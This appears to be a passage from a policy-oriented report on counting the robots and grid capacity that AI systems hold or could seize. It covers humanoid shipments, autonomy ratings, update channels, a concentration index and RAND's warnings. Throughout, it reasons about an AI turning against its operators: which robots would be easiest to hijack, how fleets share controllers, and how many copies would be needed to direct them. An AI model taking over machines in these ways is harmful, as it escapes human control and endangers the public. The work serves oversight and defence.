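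Most of the gap of about 2,900 robots between the two firms' totals comes from their figures for AgiBot and Unitree. Counterpoint Research puts AgiBot at 9,700 and Unitree at more than 7,000, while Smart Analytics Global puts them at 8,400 and 5,900, a combined difference of at least 2,400.

The disagreement about use probably comes from the word "commercial". In Counterpoint Research's breakdown, manufacturing took 13% of shipments, warehousing and logistics 5%, and service and guidance 19%. Even if all of these count as industrial or commercial, they total only 37%. To get above 70%, Smart Analytics Global would have to include about half of the robots that Counterpoint Research puts under entertainment, data production and research. It could do so without error, because some uses in those categories are also commercial. Event companies in China rent AgiBot's small humanoids to perform,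 which is both entertainment and a business, and a company that pays for a robot to record training data is a commercial customer.

The choice of words makes a big difference when measuring physical capacity. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) presented the Smart Analytics Global figures as a sign that factories were finally putting humanoids to work. Seventy per cent of 19,100 is about 13,400 robots, but on Counterpoint Research's figures, manufacturing and warehousing together received about 4,000. Counterpoint Research's breakdown is more useful here because it counts robots that move parts separately from those that dance.

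None of these sources estimates how many humanoids are in operation, but shipments give a rough upper limit. Omdia's figure for 2025 plus Smart Analytics Global's for early 2026 comes to about 32,000 humanoids shipped. The highest estimates for the same 18 months total about 42,000. Even that is less than 1% of the stock of industrial robots, and it includes humanoids that have since broken or that sit in laboratories.

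The forecasts vary even more than the counts. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting 14,000 humanoid shipments in China that year, and by June expected 50,000. Smart Analytics Global projects 60,000 shipments worldwide in 2026, and Bank of America projects 90,000. Bank of America also forecasts 1.2 million by 2030, more than the 806,000 industrial robots that IFR expects factories to install in 2029. Wang does not expect large-scale commercial use across several fields until after 2032. Morgan Stanley's revisions are a reason not to rely on such cautious forecasts, but they concern shipments, which can rise quickly while most of the robots still do no productive work.

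### What a count should record

A raw count shows where robots are being installed, and a sudden jump in installations would be a warning whatever kind of robots they were. But it treats a welding arm bolted to a factory floor the same as a humanoid that can walk out of the building. VerWey's comparison of typical hardware shows how different the two are.

| | Industrial arm | Mobile robot | Humanoid |
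| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Fixed | Wheels | Full body, human proportions |
| Main motors | 6–7 | 2–4 | 20–30 or more |
| Power | Mains, usually no battery | Battery, 1–3 kWh | Battery, typically 2–4 kWh |
| Computing | Industrial controller | Navigation computer | One or more high-performance computers |
| Cost | $20,000–150,000 | $15,000–80,000 | $50,000–500,000 |

A humanoid robot is more dangerous than a robot arm in some ways and less dangerous in others. An arm can handle heavy loads at high speed for years, and AI systems would need a great many arms to make parts if they were to survive without human maintainers. But an arm can work only on what arrives in front of it, and people can stop it by cutting the power to the building. A humanoid could carry the parts and perhaps repair the arm, but at an average of 500 watts its battery would last between four and eight hours, after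 which it would need a charger that still had electricity.

Four extra pieces of information would make the count much more useful:

- mobility: whether the robot is fixed, runs on rails, needs a flat floor or can climb stairs, and how far it can go on one charge;
- payload: how many kilograms it can lift at full reach;
- dexterity: how many joints it can move independently, and how often it succeeds at a standard set of handling tasks;
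- onboard computing: how many operations per second its own processors can perform, and whether they can run the software that controls it without a network connection.

A robot's onboard computing affects how people could stop it. Cutting the connection may stop a robot that depends on a remote server, but if the robot carries its own model, people have to reach the robot itself. Onboard computing also limits how much a software update could improve a robot after it is sold, since a better model is useful only if the robot's processors can run it.

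Suppose one country has 1,000 welding arms that can each lift 200 kilograms, and another has 1,000 humanoids that can each lift 15. They have the same number of robots, but the first country's total payload is 200 tonnes and the second's is 15. If we count only robots that can leave the room, the first country's payload falls to zero and the second's is still 15 tonnes. Both payload comparisons are valid, because one is about making things and the other is about moving around among people. Statisticians should therefore avoid combining the four measures into a single score. They could instead publish a table of how many robots fall into each combination, so that a reader could look up, for instance, the number that climb stairs, lift more than 10 kilograms and work without a network.

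Most of this data would be easy to collect because suppliers already list payload, number of joints and battery size on their data sheets. IFR would need only the number sold of each model. Success rates at handling tasks would need new tests. But a more detailed table would be limited by the rule against publishing any figure based on fewer than four suppliers. Few companies make humanoids in large numbers, so IFR often could not publish figures for the most capable combinations. A government with legal power to demand the data could see those figures, even if it had to keep them confidential.

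## How independently robots work

Most of the 5 million industrial robots in operation are not controlled by AI. A typical one follows a fixed script, such as moving vials between two points in a pharmaceutical plant. Others move only when a person steers them from a distance (teleoperation). *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment of autonomous robots for the research organisation Epoch AI, excludes both groups, which together make up the large majority of industrial robots in use. Even Amazon's roughly one million robots mostly have limited autonomy.

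An AI that had turned against its operators could find teleoperated robots easier to seize than scripted ones. A teleoperated robot already has cameras and takes commands over a network, so an AI that captured the connection could try to steer the robot in its operator's place. To use a scripted arm, the AI would have to reprogram it, possibly without a camera to show what was in front of the arm.

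### Three scales of autonomy

The best-known autonomy scale is an engineering standard for cars, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which has six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering or speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is switched on, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system must be able to bring the car to safety without a person taking over, though only in the conditions its designers chose, such as one district in good weather. Level 5 removes the limit on conditions.

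A car therefore moves up a level when responsibility passes from the person to the machine, even if it drives no better. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the head of the committee behind the standard describes a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car. The vehicle is Level 3 if a remote worker steers it past with a joystick, and Level 4 if the worker sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself. The levels reflect what the designers intended, so two Level 4 fleets would share a label even if one needed help a hundred times as often.

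A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a scale for unmanned machines of every kind. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) explain that a machine can move up the scale on any of three axes: how complex its missions are, how complex its surroundings are, and how little human help it needs. They point out that needing nobody during a wash cycle doesn't make a washing machine highly autonomous.

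The NIST group proposed several measures of human help, including the share of mission time when people intervene and the share of the plan that people wrote. It left many other scales undefined and doubted that a single score combining the three axes would be informative. It also hadn't settled whether an ant and a robot have the same level of autonomy if neither needs help.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compares AI with human abilities on scales from 1 to 5. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* put the best systems of November 2024 at Level 2 for both manipulation and "robotic intelligence" (combining movement, perception and decision-making). To reach Level 3 in manipulation, robots must reliably handle objects of varying shape, size and weight in moderately cluttered places. Level 3 in robotic intelligence requires them to carry out multi-step tasks and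 work with people reliably. The OECD expects a robot at Level 5 in manipulation to be able to help a person get dressed.

The OECD ratings may already be out of date. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for robots, announced a memory system that lets its models perform complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. The ratings also describe the most advanced systems, so a few laboratory robots could raise them while millions of factory arms stayed the same. The NIST axes are best for measuring physical capacity because they apply to any machine and separate the difficulty of the work from the amount of human help.

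### Epoch AI's ratings

Rivière and Denain chose 14 tasks in industry, the home and navigation, and looked for the robot that did each one best, whether or not it was a humanoid. They had four criteria: reliability, speed compared with a person, cost (including operating constraints), and transfer, which is the ability to cope with new places and objects. They then put each task into one of five categories:

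- early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task;
- significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints;
- validated in lab: robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled surroundings;
- pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of operations;
- production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

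| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick and place varied items | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan arm handles rigid and fragile goods at close to human speed |
| Navigate underwater | Production deployment | Submersibles inspect pipes and cables commercially |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot deployment | Autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers at Narita Airport |
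| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Wheeled robots and drones serve small areas |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | A humanoid was 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Fold laundry | Validated in lab | A robot succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but 75% of harder items |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | A robot put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes |
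| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots plug cables into exposed ports, but none has worked inside a case |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Robots have used keys, but not with unfamiliar locks |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Different robots do parts of the job |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | A humanoid poured water on leaves and the floor |
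| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot has taken a bag out of an indoor bin and closed it |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions planks while a person does the screwing |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Robots cook ingredients that people have already cut up |

Robots did well at navigation because it requires less precision than handling objects. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking works because a company can design the warehouse around the robot. Vulcan operates in an area without people and requests help when it can't handle an item. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers, appears to be faster than human workers, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots succeed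 more than 99% of the time.

Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day, which partly makes up for it. In that time, a robot three times slower than a person does the equivalent of 6 hours and 40 minutes of human work, or most of a shift, while one ten times slower does two hours' worth.

Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, or applying learned skills to new situations. Physical Intelligence's robot could open a door with a key, but it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. The task came from the "Robot Olympics", a set of difficult challenges that also included spreading peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the challenges says he "wildly underestimated" robots with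 only cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots beat his test within months, but their average success rate was about 52%.

The ratings cover only the best robot, so they don't show how many robots can do the same. Much of the evidence comes from companies' own demonstrations, which tend to show robots in favourable conditions. None of the 14 tasks is repairing machinery, which AI systems would need to survive without human maintainers. The nearest is connecting cables inside a computer, a basic skill for running a data centre, and no robot had attempted the full task. Factories may solve the easier parts first. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and reports 99% reliability at human speed.

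### Results since February 2026

Newer evidence changes at least one rating. Rivière and Denain kept laundry at "validated in lab" because commercial folding robots handled only towels and napkins. Later that month, Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from Weave, a company whose robots fold T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts and trousers at a laundromat in San Francisco. That is a pilot deployment by Epoch's definition. The robot worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), and remote staff stepped in when it made mistakes.

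Another partner, Ultra, has robots packing real orders in American warehouses, and one of them completed a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. Packing was not among Epoch's tasks, but it is harder than simple picking because it involves soft packaging and a wide range of items.

Package sorting is close to a higher rating. Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts for a full eight-hour shift at the company's car factory, and their success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). But car parts in a company's own factory are more predictable than a stream of parcels, so the logistics company GXO may provide a better test. It plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*).

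Recent figures confirm that Stretch belongs in the top category. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week.

The largest gains in reliability and speed come from the robotics company Generalist. Its April 2026 model, described in Generalist's *GEN-1*, averaged a 99% success rate on tasks where the company's previous model averaged 64%. It packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human help, and folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. A speedup that large would close most of the speed gap for robots at the faster end of Epoch's range. But Generalist trained the model on about an hour of robot data for each task, and the model fell short of 99% on some other tasks.

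Household work in general remains much harder. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for the 88% figure. This is compatible with Generalist's 99%, because a developer who picks a task and collects data for it has removed most of the transfer problem. There are early signs of progress on transfer, too. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, can recombine skills it learned in training, much as a language model recombines pieces of text.

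### General-purpose models in robot bodies

The robots above mostly run models that their developers trained for robotics. Anthropic has tested whether general-purpose language models can also control robots. In August 2025, it gave two teams of four employees one day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. None of them were robotics experts, and only one team could use Claude. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

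Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect advice online and needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball on its own. Two teams are a tiny sample. Anthropic's employees also use Claude every day, so those working without it may have been unusually slow.

The follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), removed the human teams and gave most of the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. The model from the first experiment could not do the tasks alone at all. A researcher still approved Opus 4.7's commands, so the robot was not strictly AI-controlled. Opus 4.7 could move the robot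 behind the ball, but it pushed the ball too clumsily to bring it back.

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, ran a much larger set of tests on twelve models from five companies. The bodies included a robotic arm, a quadruped and a humanoid, mostly in simulation. The researchers also varied the connection between model and body:

- direct control: the model chooses forces or movements one step at a time;
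- programmatic control: the model writes a program that controls the body;
- policy control: the model gives high-level commands to a controller that someone has already trained;
- reinforcement learning supervision: the model trains a new controller by trial and error and then uses it.

With direct control of the arm, the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, improved from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks when the researchers gave it a cursor for checking what was at a given point in the camera image and how far away it was. With a ready-made walking controller for the quadruped, the same model scored up to 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

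In the tests of direct control over legged robots, the researchers made the task easier by pausing the simulation while each model chose its next move. Balancing in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A trained controller largely avoids this problem by handling the fast movements itself.

The researchers also paired the language models with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. On familiar tasks, every pairing did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, partly because the language model overrode good suggestions. On three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could never complete, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded. General-purpose models may therefore be most useful to robots in unfamiliar situations.

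In tests on a real quadruped, one model saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door, and none of the models could complete a lap of the office corridors. The models were from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and Berman and colleagues expect later ones to do better.

Because success depends so much on how a model is connected to a robot, no single score can measure how well the model controls robots. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model by itself will understate what it can do with a competent controller. Such controllers are widely available for most commercial quadrupeds, so an AI that took over a fleet of these robots would not have to work out how to make them walk.

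### Better software for the same machines

Better software can make robots more autonomous without anyone building new ones. Ultra reports that its robots became faster and more reliable with each new generation of Physical Intelligence's model. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the model's early training, people had to intervene half as often per load of laundry. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embodied AI* that software improvements could make robots advance quickly and leave policymakers less time to respond.

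Suppose a company has 1,000 warehouse robots, and people steer each one remotely for half of its working hours. If a software update cuts that share to 10%, the fleet's independent work rises from 500 to 900 robot-hours per hour of operation, but a count of robots would show no change. With the old software, the company would have had to buy 800 more robots to get the same increase.

A robot's hardware still limits what it can do on its own. Better software can't let a bolted-down arm move around or reach farther, and an arm without cameras would need new equipment to respond to its surroundings. A useful census would record each robot's sensors and software version, and whether outside software can control it. Testers could then estimate how much independent work existing robots would do with the best available software, and repeat the estimate after each major release.

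### Three measures to collect

Companies with remote staff probably already have the data for two measures of independence:

- interventions per operating hour: how often a person corrects, resets or takes over a robot;
- remote share: the percentage of operating hours during which a person controls it.

The percentage of time a robot works autonomously and the number of human interventions can each mislead without the other. Ultra's 96.4% autonomy leaves about 17 minutes of human control in an eight-hour shift, which could be 35 interventions of 30 seconds each, or three or four of five minutes. Frequent short interventions suggest a robot that often makes small mistakes, while rare long ones suggest one that usually works but sometimes gets completely stuck. Companies should also report interventions in the same unit. Weave reports them per load of laundry, which nobody can compare with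 a warehouse robot's rate.

Even a low intervention rate can hide a heavy dependence on people. Suppose a repair takes 100 steps, the robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and any failure stops the job. The chance of finishing without help is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. With people on call, the robot would finish nearly every repair and need about one intervention each time, so it would look almost independent. If those people refused to help, 63% of repairs would stop partway. To finish 99% of repairs alone, the robot would need to succeed at 99.99% of steps.

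This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the robot never recovers from one. If it could correct nine in ten of its mistakes, the effective success rate per step would be 99.9%, and it would finish about 90% of repairs. Companies should therefore report how often a robot recovers without help, as well as how often a person steps in.

The third measure is success in unfamiliar settings, and measuring it would require independent tests. Testers could choose 50 sites that the developer had never seen, give the robot the same job once at each, and publish the success rate before the developer collected any new data. If the true rate were 90%, the measured rate would usually be within about 8 percentage points of it.

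Existing comparisons don't show how often robot models succeed. RoboArena, a community-run service, has volunteers compare models in pairs and ranks the models by the results, as It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains. The ranking shows only which models are better than others. It is also open to manipulation. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as evaluators and then often failed to complete the comparisons RoboArena had assigned them.

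Testers would also have to decide how to word the instructions. In one early experiment with π0.7, the robot succeeded at an air fryer task 5% of the time. After researchers spent half an hour improving their explanation of the task, the rate rose to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. A customer would want to know how the robot performs with ordinary instructions. The higher figure is more relevant to estimating what an AI could do with robots it had seized, because the AI could keep rewriting the instructions until they worked.

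## How many machines one AI system could command

The danger from robots depends on how many would turn against people together, as well as on how independently they work. Suppose a country has a million robots and every AI system has a 1% chance of defecting in a given year. If one system runs all the robots, there is a 1% chance of losing all of them at once. If a thousand unrelated systems run a thousand robots each, the expected loss is the same, 10,000 robots a year, but the chance of losing even a tenth of the robots in one year is practically zero.

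The country with a thousand systems would have far more incidents. The chance that at least one system defects during the year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

so some robots would almost certainly turn on people every year. But each incident would involve only a thousand robots, and it would warn people about the rest. The country with one system could go for decades without an incident and then lose every robot in a day.

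This calculation only works if the thousand systems are unrelated. Christiano's argument that one defection encourages others is a reason to doubt that they are. The systems may also be under common command, since machines with different names and owners often depend on the same model, server or supplier.

### How machines come to share a controller

Remote updates give the most control, because a company can use them to replace the software in all of its machines. An update can make a machine do anything its hardware allows, including things it has never done before. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo updated every vehicle affected by one recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The Next Web (2026) reports that the recall covered more than 3,000 vehicles.

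Many machines also receive commands from a company's servers. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how a software engineer tried to steer his own DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller, and DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and DJI fixed it. One person could reach vacuums in thousands of homes because they all relied on the same servers.

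Machines that share a controller can also fail together without anyone taking them over. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, China, and some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes. The cause was still unclear nine days later, when Spooky reported the incident in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (2026). The cars probably shared a point of failure, which could have been the servers, the network or the driving software.

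Fleet scheduling software has narrower control, since it mostly decides where machines go and in what order. In 2025, Amazon announced that an AI model called DeepFleet would coordinate the movements of its million robots, in more than 300 facilities, and cut their travel time by 10%. Amazon's technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), describes a more limited role. A central coordinator assigns tasks on a warehouse floor. DeepFleet was a set of four models that researchers had tested only on forecasting the movements of robots on seven floors over the next 60 seconds. Rerouting robots was a planned use.

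A million robots in 300 facilities averages about 3,300 per facility, which is a better guide than the total to how many robots one coordinator directed at the time. The robots could also only drive forward, turn, load, unload and wait. Anyone who seized the coordinator could cause a traffic jam, but would need the update channel to make the robots perform new actions.

Robots from rival companies may also run related models. In March 2026, the chip company NVIDIA (2026) announced that AgiBot and four other companies were adopting its GR00T models for their humanoids. According to NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), one version, GR00T N1.7, has a component based on Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AgiBot's main competitor, Unitree, built its own robot model, *UnifoLM-VLA-0*, on the older Qwen2.5-VL.

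A shared base model is a much weaker link between machines than a shared update channel. Alibaba can't send orders through a model that another company has downloaded, and both NVIDIA and Unitree trained their versions further. But models built on the same base could inherit the same flaw or react to the same signal in the same way, and either would be enough for correlated defection. It is uncertain how much of a hidden tendency would survive the extra training.

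One supplier can control several of these channels, since it may build the machine, run the servers and release the updates. A software supplier can also connect machines from different manufacturers. NVIDIA reports that Skild AI, a developer of robot software, is putting a shared "intelligence layer" into robots from both ABB and Universal Robots. Shared hardware matters less, because making a robot's computer doesn't by itself allow a company to command the robot. Four large manufacturers are adding NVIDIA's computers to their controllers. Together they have more than 2 million robots installed, but that total includes robots they sold earlier.

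An AI with access to a million robots could direct them with a plausible amount of computing. The language models that Berman and colleagues tested took up to 5 seconds per command. If each robot had a trained controller for its movements and needed a new high-level instruction once a minute, one copy of a model could direct 12 robots, and a million robots would need about 83,000 copies. Karnofsky's hypothetical developer could run 300 million copies. Robots that carried the model on board would not need any of those copies, so access to the machines is likely to be the main limit.

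### RAND's warning about software updates

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), combines projections for mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, and finds that the total is far larger than the US federal civilian and military workforce, including reserves. If an adversary used AI to take control of robots on a large scale, the robots would vastly outnumber the officials responsible for protecting the public.

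This is a weak comparison of strength because it sets the world's robots against one country's workforce and counts a small drone the same as a self-driving lorry. It is more convincing as a point about oversight. Officials could never inspect so many robots one at a time, but they could inspect the far fewer companies that send the robots updates.

The paper's main warning is that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI or a person using one. Its greatest concern is robots that combine high mobility, dexterous manipulation, and onboard computers powerful enough to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Such a robot could reach a target, use tools there and keep working offline. A hacked Roomba vacuum cleaner, by contrast, could do little harm. A count of the machines on each update channel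 should therefore show how many have all three features.

Several of RAND's proposals would make it harder for one AI system to command many robots. Robots could be designed to accept updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station, and to ignore wireless signals from anyone but authorised controllers. Governments could forbid AGI from writing or installing robot control software without direct human approval.

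The rule about charging stations would stop an attacker from changing a whole fleet within minutes, but it would only briefly delay a harmful update from the supplier. Humanoids in steady use have to recharge every few hours, so most of a busy fleet could install the update within a day, and people would have to discover the problem in that time. The rule about human approval would help more here, provided that the approvers could recognise a harmful update.

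Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, ways to limit the dangerous combinations of features without harming competitiveness, because the same features make robots useful. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They prefer restrictions that depend on where a robot works, and would completely ban only the worst combinations, such as armed AGI robots in civilian use. They don't estimate how much money these restrictions would cost, so it is hard to judge whether a particular one would be worthwhile.

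They also fear that China will dominate the robot industry, and strict rules for American manufacturers could make that more likely. TechNode reports that Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Restricting what companies can sell in the United States, wherever they are based, would partly avoid this problem.

Removing remote access could make robots less safe in other ways. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for AI safety in robots, point out that without remote access, people might have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut down or reconfigure a fleet. A permanent connection avoids those visits but creates a security risk. Waymo repaired its robotaxis quickly through the kind of connection that an attacker would want.

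### Capacity AI holds and capacity it could seize

Held capacity is the machines that AI already controls, and seizable capacity is the other machines it could take over. A count of held capacity alone could be falsely reassuring, since a country might report that AI controlled 1% of its robots and then lose most of the others to an AI that was good at hacking. Similarly, a count made the day before the engineer connected to his vacuum cleaner would have missed the 7,000 he could soon control.

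But people can also count reachable machines, meaning those whose behavior someone can change from a distance. Suppliers generally know which of their products accept remote commands or updates. The best example is *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the industry association SolarPower Europe. It estimates how much generating capacity each maker of solar inverters could manipulate. Inverters convert the output of solar panels into a form the grid can use, and many of them connect to the maker's servers.

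DNV assumed that each maker could remotely control or update 70% of the capacity it shipped to Europe between 2015 and 2023. Huawei shipped 114 gigawatts (GW), so it could reach about 80 GW. DNV counts seven makers that could each reach more than 10 GW and 13 that could each reach more than 5 GW. Its shipment figures give six and 12, but the counts match if the category "all others" is treated as a single maker. DNV's simulations suggest that an attacker who compromised 3 GW could significantly affect Europe's grid, and on either count several makers could each reach far more than that.

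Held and reachable capacity can differ widely for cars. Tesla reported 1.48 million active subscriptions to its driving software, FSD, in the second quarter of 2026, and 9.7 million cars delivered in total. A car is AI-controlled while FSD is driving, even though the driver is supposed to watch the road. Tesla can also send updates to cars without a subscription. The 9.7 million is an upper limit on reachable cars, since it includes scrapped cars and some that lack the hardware to drive themselves.

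| Fleet | Held by AI | Reachable through one company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo robotaxis in the US, spring 2026 | About 3,800 cars | About 3,800 cars |
| Tesla cars, mid-2026 | About 1.48 million, while FSD is driving | Up to 9.7 million |
| Amazon warehouse robots, 2025 | Unknown | Up to 1 million |
| Huawei solar inverters in Europe, 2023 | Unknown | About 80 GW |

A count of reachable machines can overstate how many an AI could control, because it may be able to reach a machine without being able to control it. DNV assumes that anyone with remote access to an inverter can start it, stop it and change its software, which will not be true of every installation. The count can also be too low, because it misses connections that owners have added themselves, offline machines that an AI could persuade someone to connect, and flaws that nobody has found yet.

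Statisticians should therefore publish both held capacity, which AI could use immediately, and reachable capacity, which is a rough upper limit on what it could gain through existing connections. They should also record who approves each supplier's updates. If a supplier let an AI system release updates without a person's approval, that system could take over the supplier's whole fleet even if nobody had built or connected a new machine.

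### A concentration index

Economists measure how far a few companies dominate a market by squaring each company's share and adding up the results. This is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if one company has the whole market and 0.1 if ten companies have equal shares. It equals the chance that two machines picked at random come from the same company, which makes it a natural measure of common command.

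AgiBot shipped 44% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 and Unitree shipped 31%, according to the Smart Analytics Global figures that Human Progress quotes. These two companies alone give

0.44² + 0.31² ≈ 0.29

The true figure must be slightly higher because other companies made the remaining 25%. It would be 0.35 if a single company had made that entire 25%. Counterpoint Research gives the next three companies shares of 5%, 4.4% and 2.9%, and including them leaves the index at about 0.29. The market is about as concentrated as one with three or four equal companies. The Omdia shipment figures in CGTN (2026) give an index of about 0.27 for 2025, so concentration may have risen a little, although the two figures come from different firms' counts.

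The index doesn't depend on the size of the market. A company that made the world's only ten robots would score 1. European solar inverters score about 0.15 on DNV's shipment figures, or half as much as humanoids, but the largest inverter maker can reach enough capacity to threaten a power grid. Multiplying the index by the number of machines corrects for this. The result is the average number of machines that share a supplier with a machine picked at random, including that machine:

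M = N × H

where N is the total number of machines. For the million robots at the start of this argument, M is a million with one system and a thousand with a thousand equal systems. For the 19,100 humanoids in the Smart Analytics Global count, it is about 5,500. For inverters, using gigawatts instead of machines and keeping DNV's 70%, it is about 37 GW. Governments should track M as well as H, because M rises when a fleet grows even if no company gains market share.

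### Why supplier share is a poor substitute for model share

An index of suppliers can overstate how many robots one AI system could command, because two robots from the same company may run unrelated models. Many of Unitree's robots go to researchers, who often install their own software. NVIDIA has released a version of its GR00T model that makes a Unitree G1 pick up apples. NVIDIA (2026) has announced a humanoid for universities that combines a Unitree body with NVIDIA's computer and models.

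The index can also understate how many machines one AI system could command, because rival companies may use the same model. AgiBot is adopting GR00T while developing its own model. If every AgiBot and Unitree robot ran the same model, the index by model would be at least 0.75², or about 0.56. If every buyer installed an unrelated model, it would be close to zero. The published figures don't show where the true value falls in this range.

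Disclosure would solve most of this problem. For each product, suppliers could report how many machines are in use, which model and version they run, which earlier model that model was derived from, who can send the machines commands or updates, and whether they work without a connection. Regulators could then calculate separate indices for models, servers and update channels. They might have to keep the details confidential, since a list of the most widely shared channels would help an attacker.

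Some companies already disclose parts of this information. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* page names the Qwen model behind that component of GR00T, but not the number of robots that use the component. Recall filings, by contrast, can reveal the number of machines. When Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis in May 2026, The Next Web noted that the company had effectively published the size of its US fleet for the first time. For a later recall of 3,871 vehicles, NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo identified the affected vehicles partly by the software on each one.

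Waymo could do this because it owns its vehicles. A company that sells robots would have to rely on its update servers' records, which would omit any robot whose owner had disconnected it or replaced its software. Owners of large fleets could report those robots themselves.

Regulators would also have to decide when two models count as the same. They could calculate the index once for identical versions only, to show how many robots a single bad update could affect, and again for all models with a common ancestor, to show how many might have inherited the same flaw.

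## How much of the power grid AI runs

Robots need electricity, and so do the data centres that would direct them. An AI that controlled a power grid could cut off its opponents' power without using robots, and people who still controlled the grid could cut off the AI's. Much of the grid already runs without a person approving each action, but most of that automation predates modern AI and works differently.

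### How a grid recovers from a failure

A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Operators track the balance through the frequency of the alternating current, which should be 50 cycles per second in Europe and Australia and 60 in North America. The frequency falls when generation is too low and rises when it is too high.

Suppose lightning strikes the line from a 700-megawatt (MW) power station. Within about a tenth of a second, a protective relay detects the abnormal current and opens a circuit breaker, which disconnects the line to limit the damage. The grid has lost 700 MW, so its frequency starts to fall. Over the next few seconds, governors at other power stations let more steam or water into their turbines, and batteries increase their output. If this is not enough, other relays disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies.

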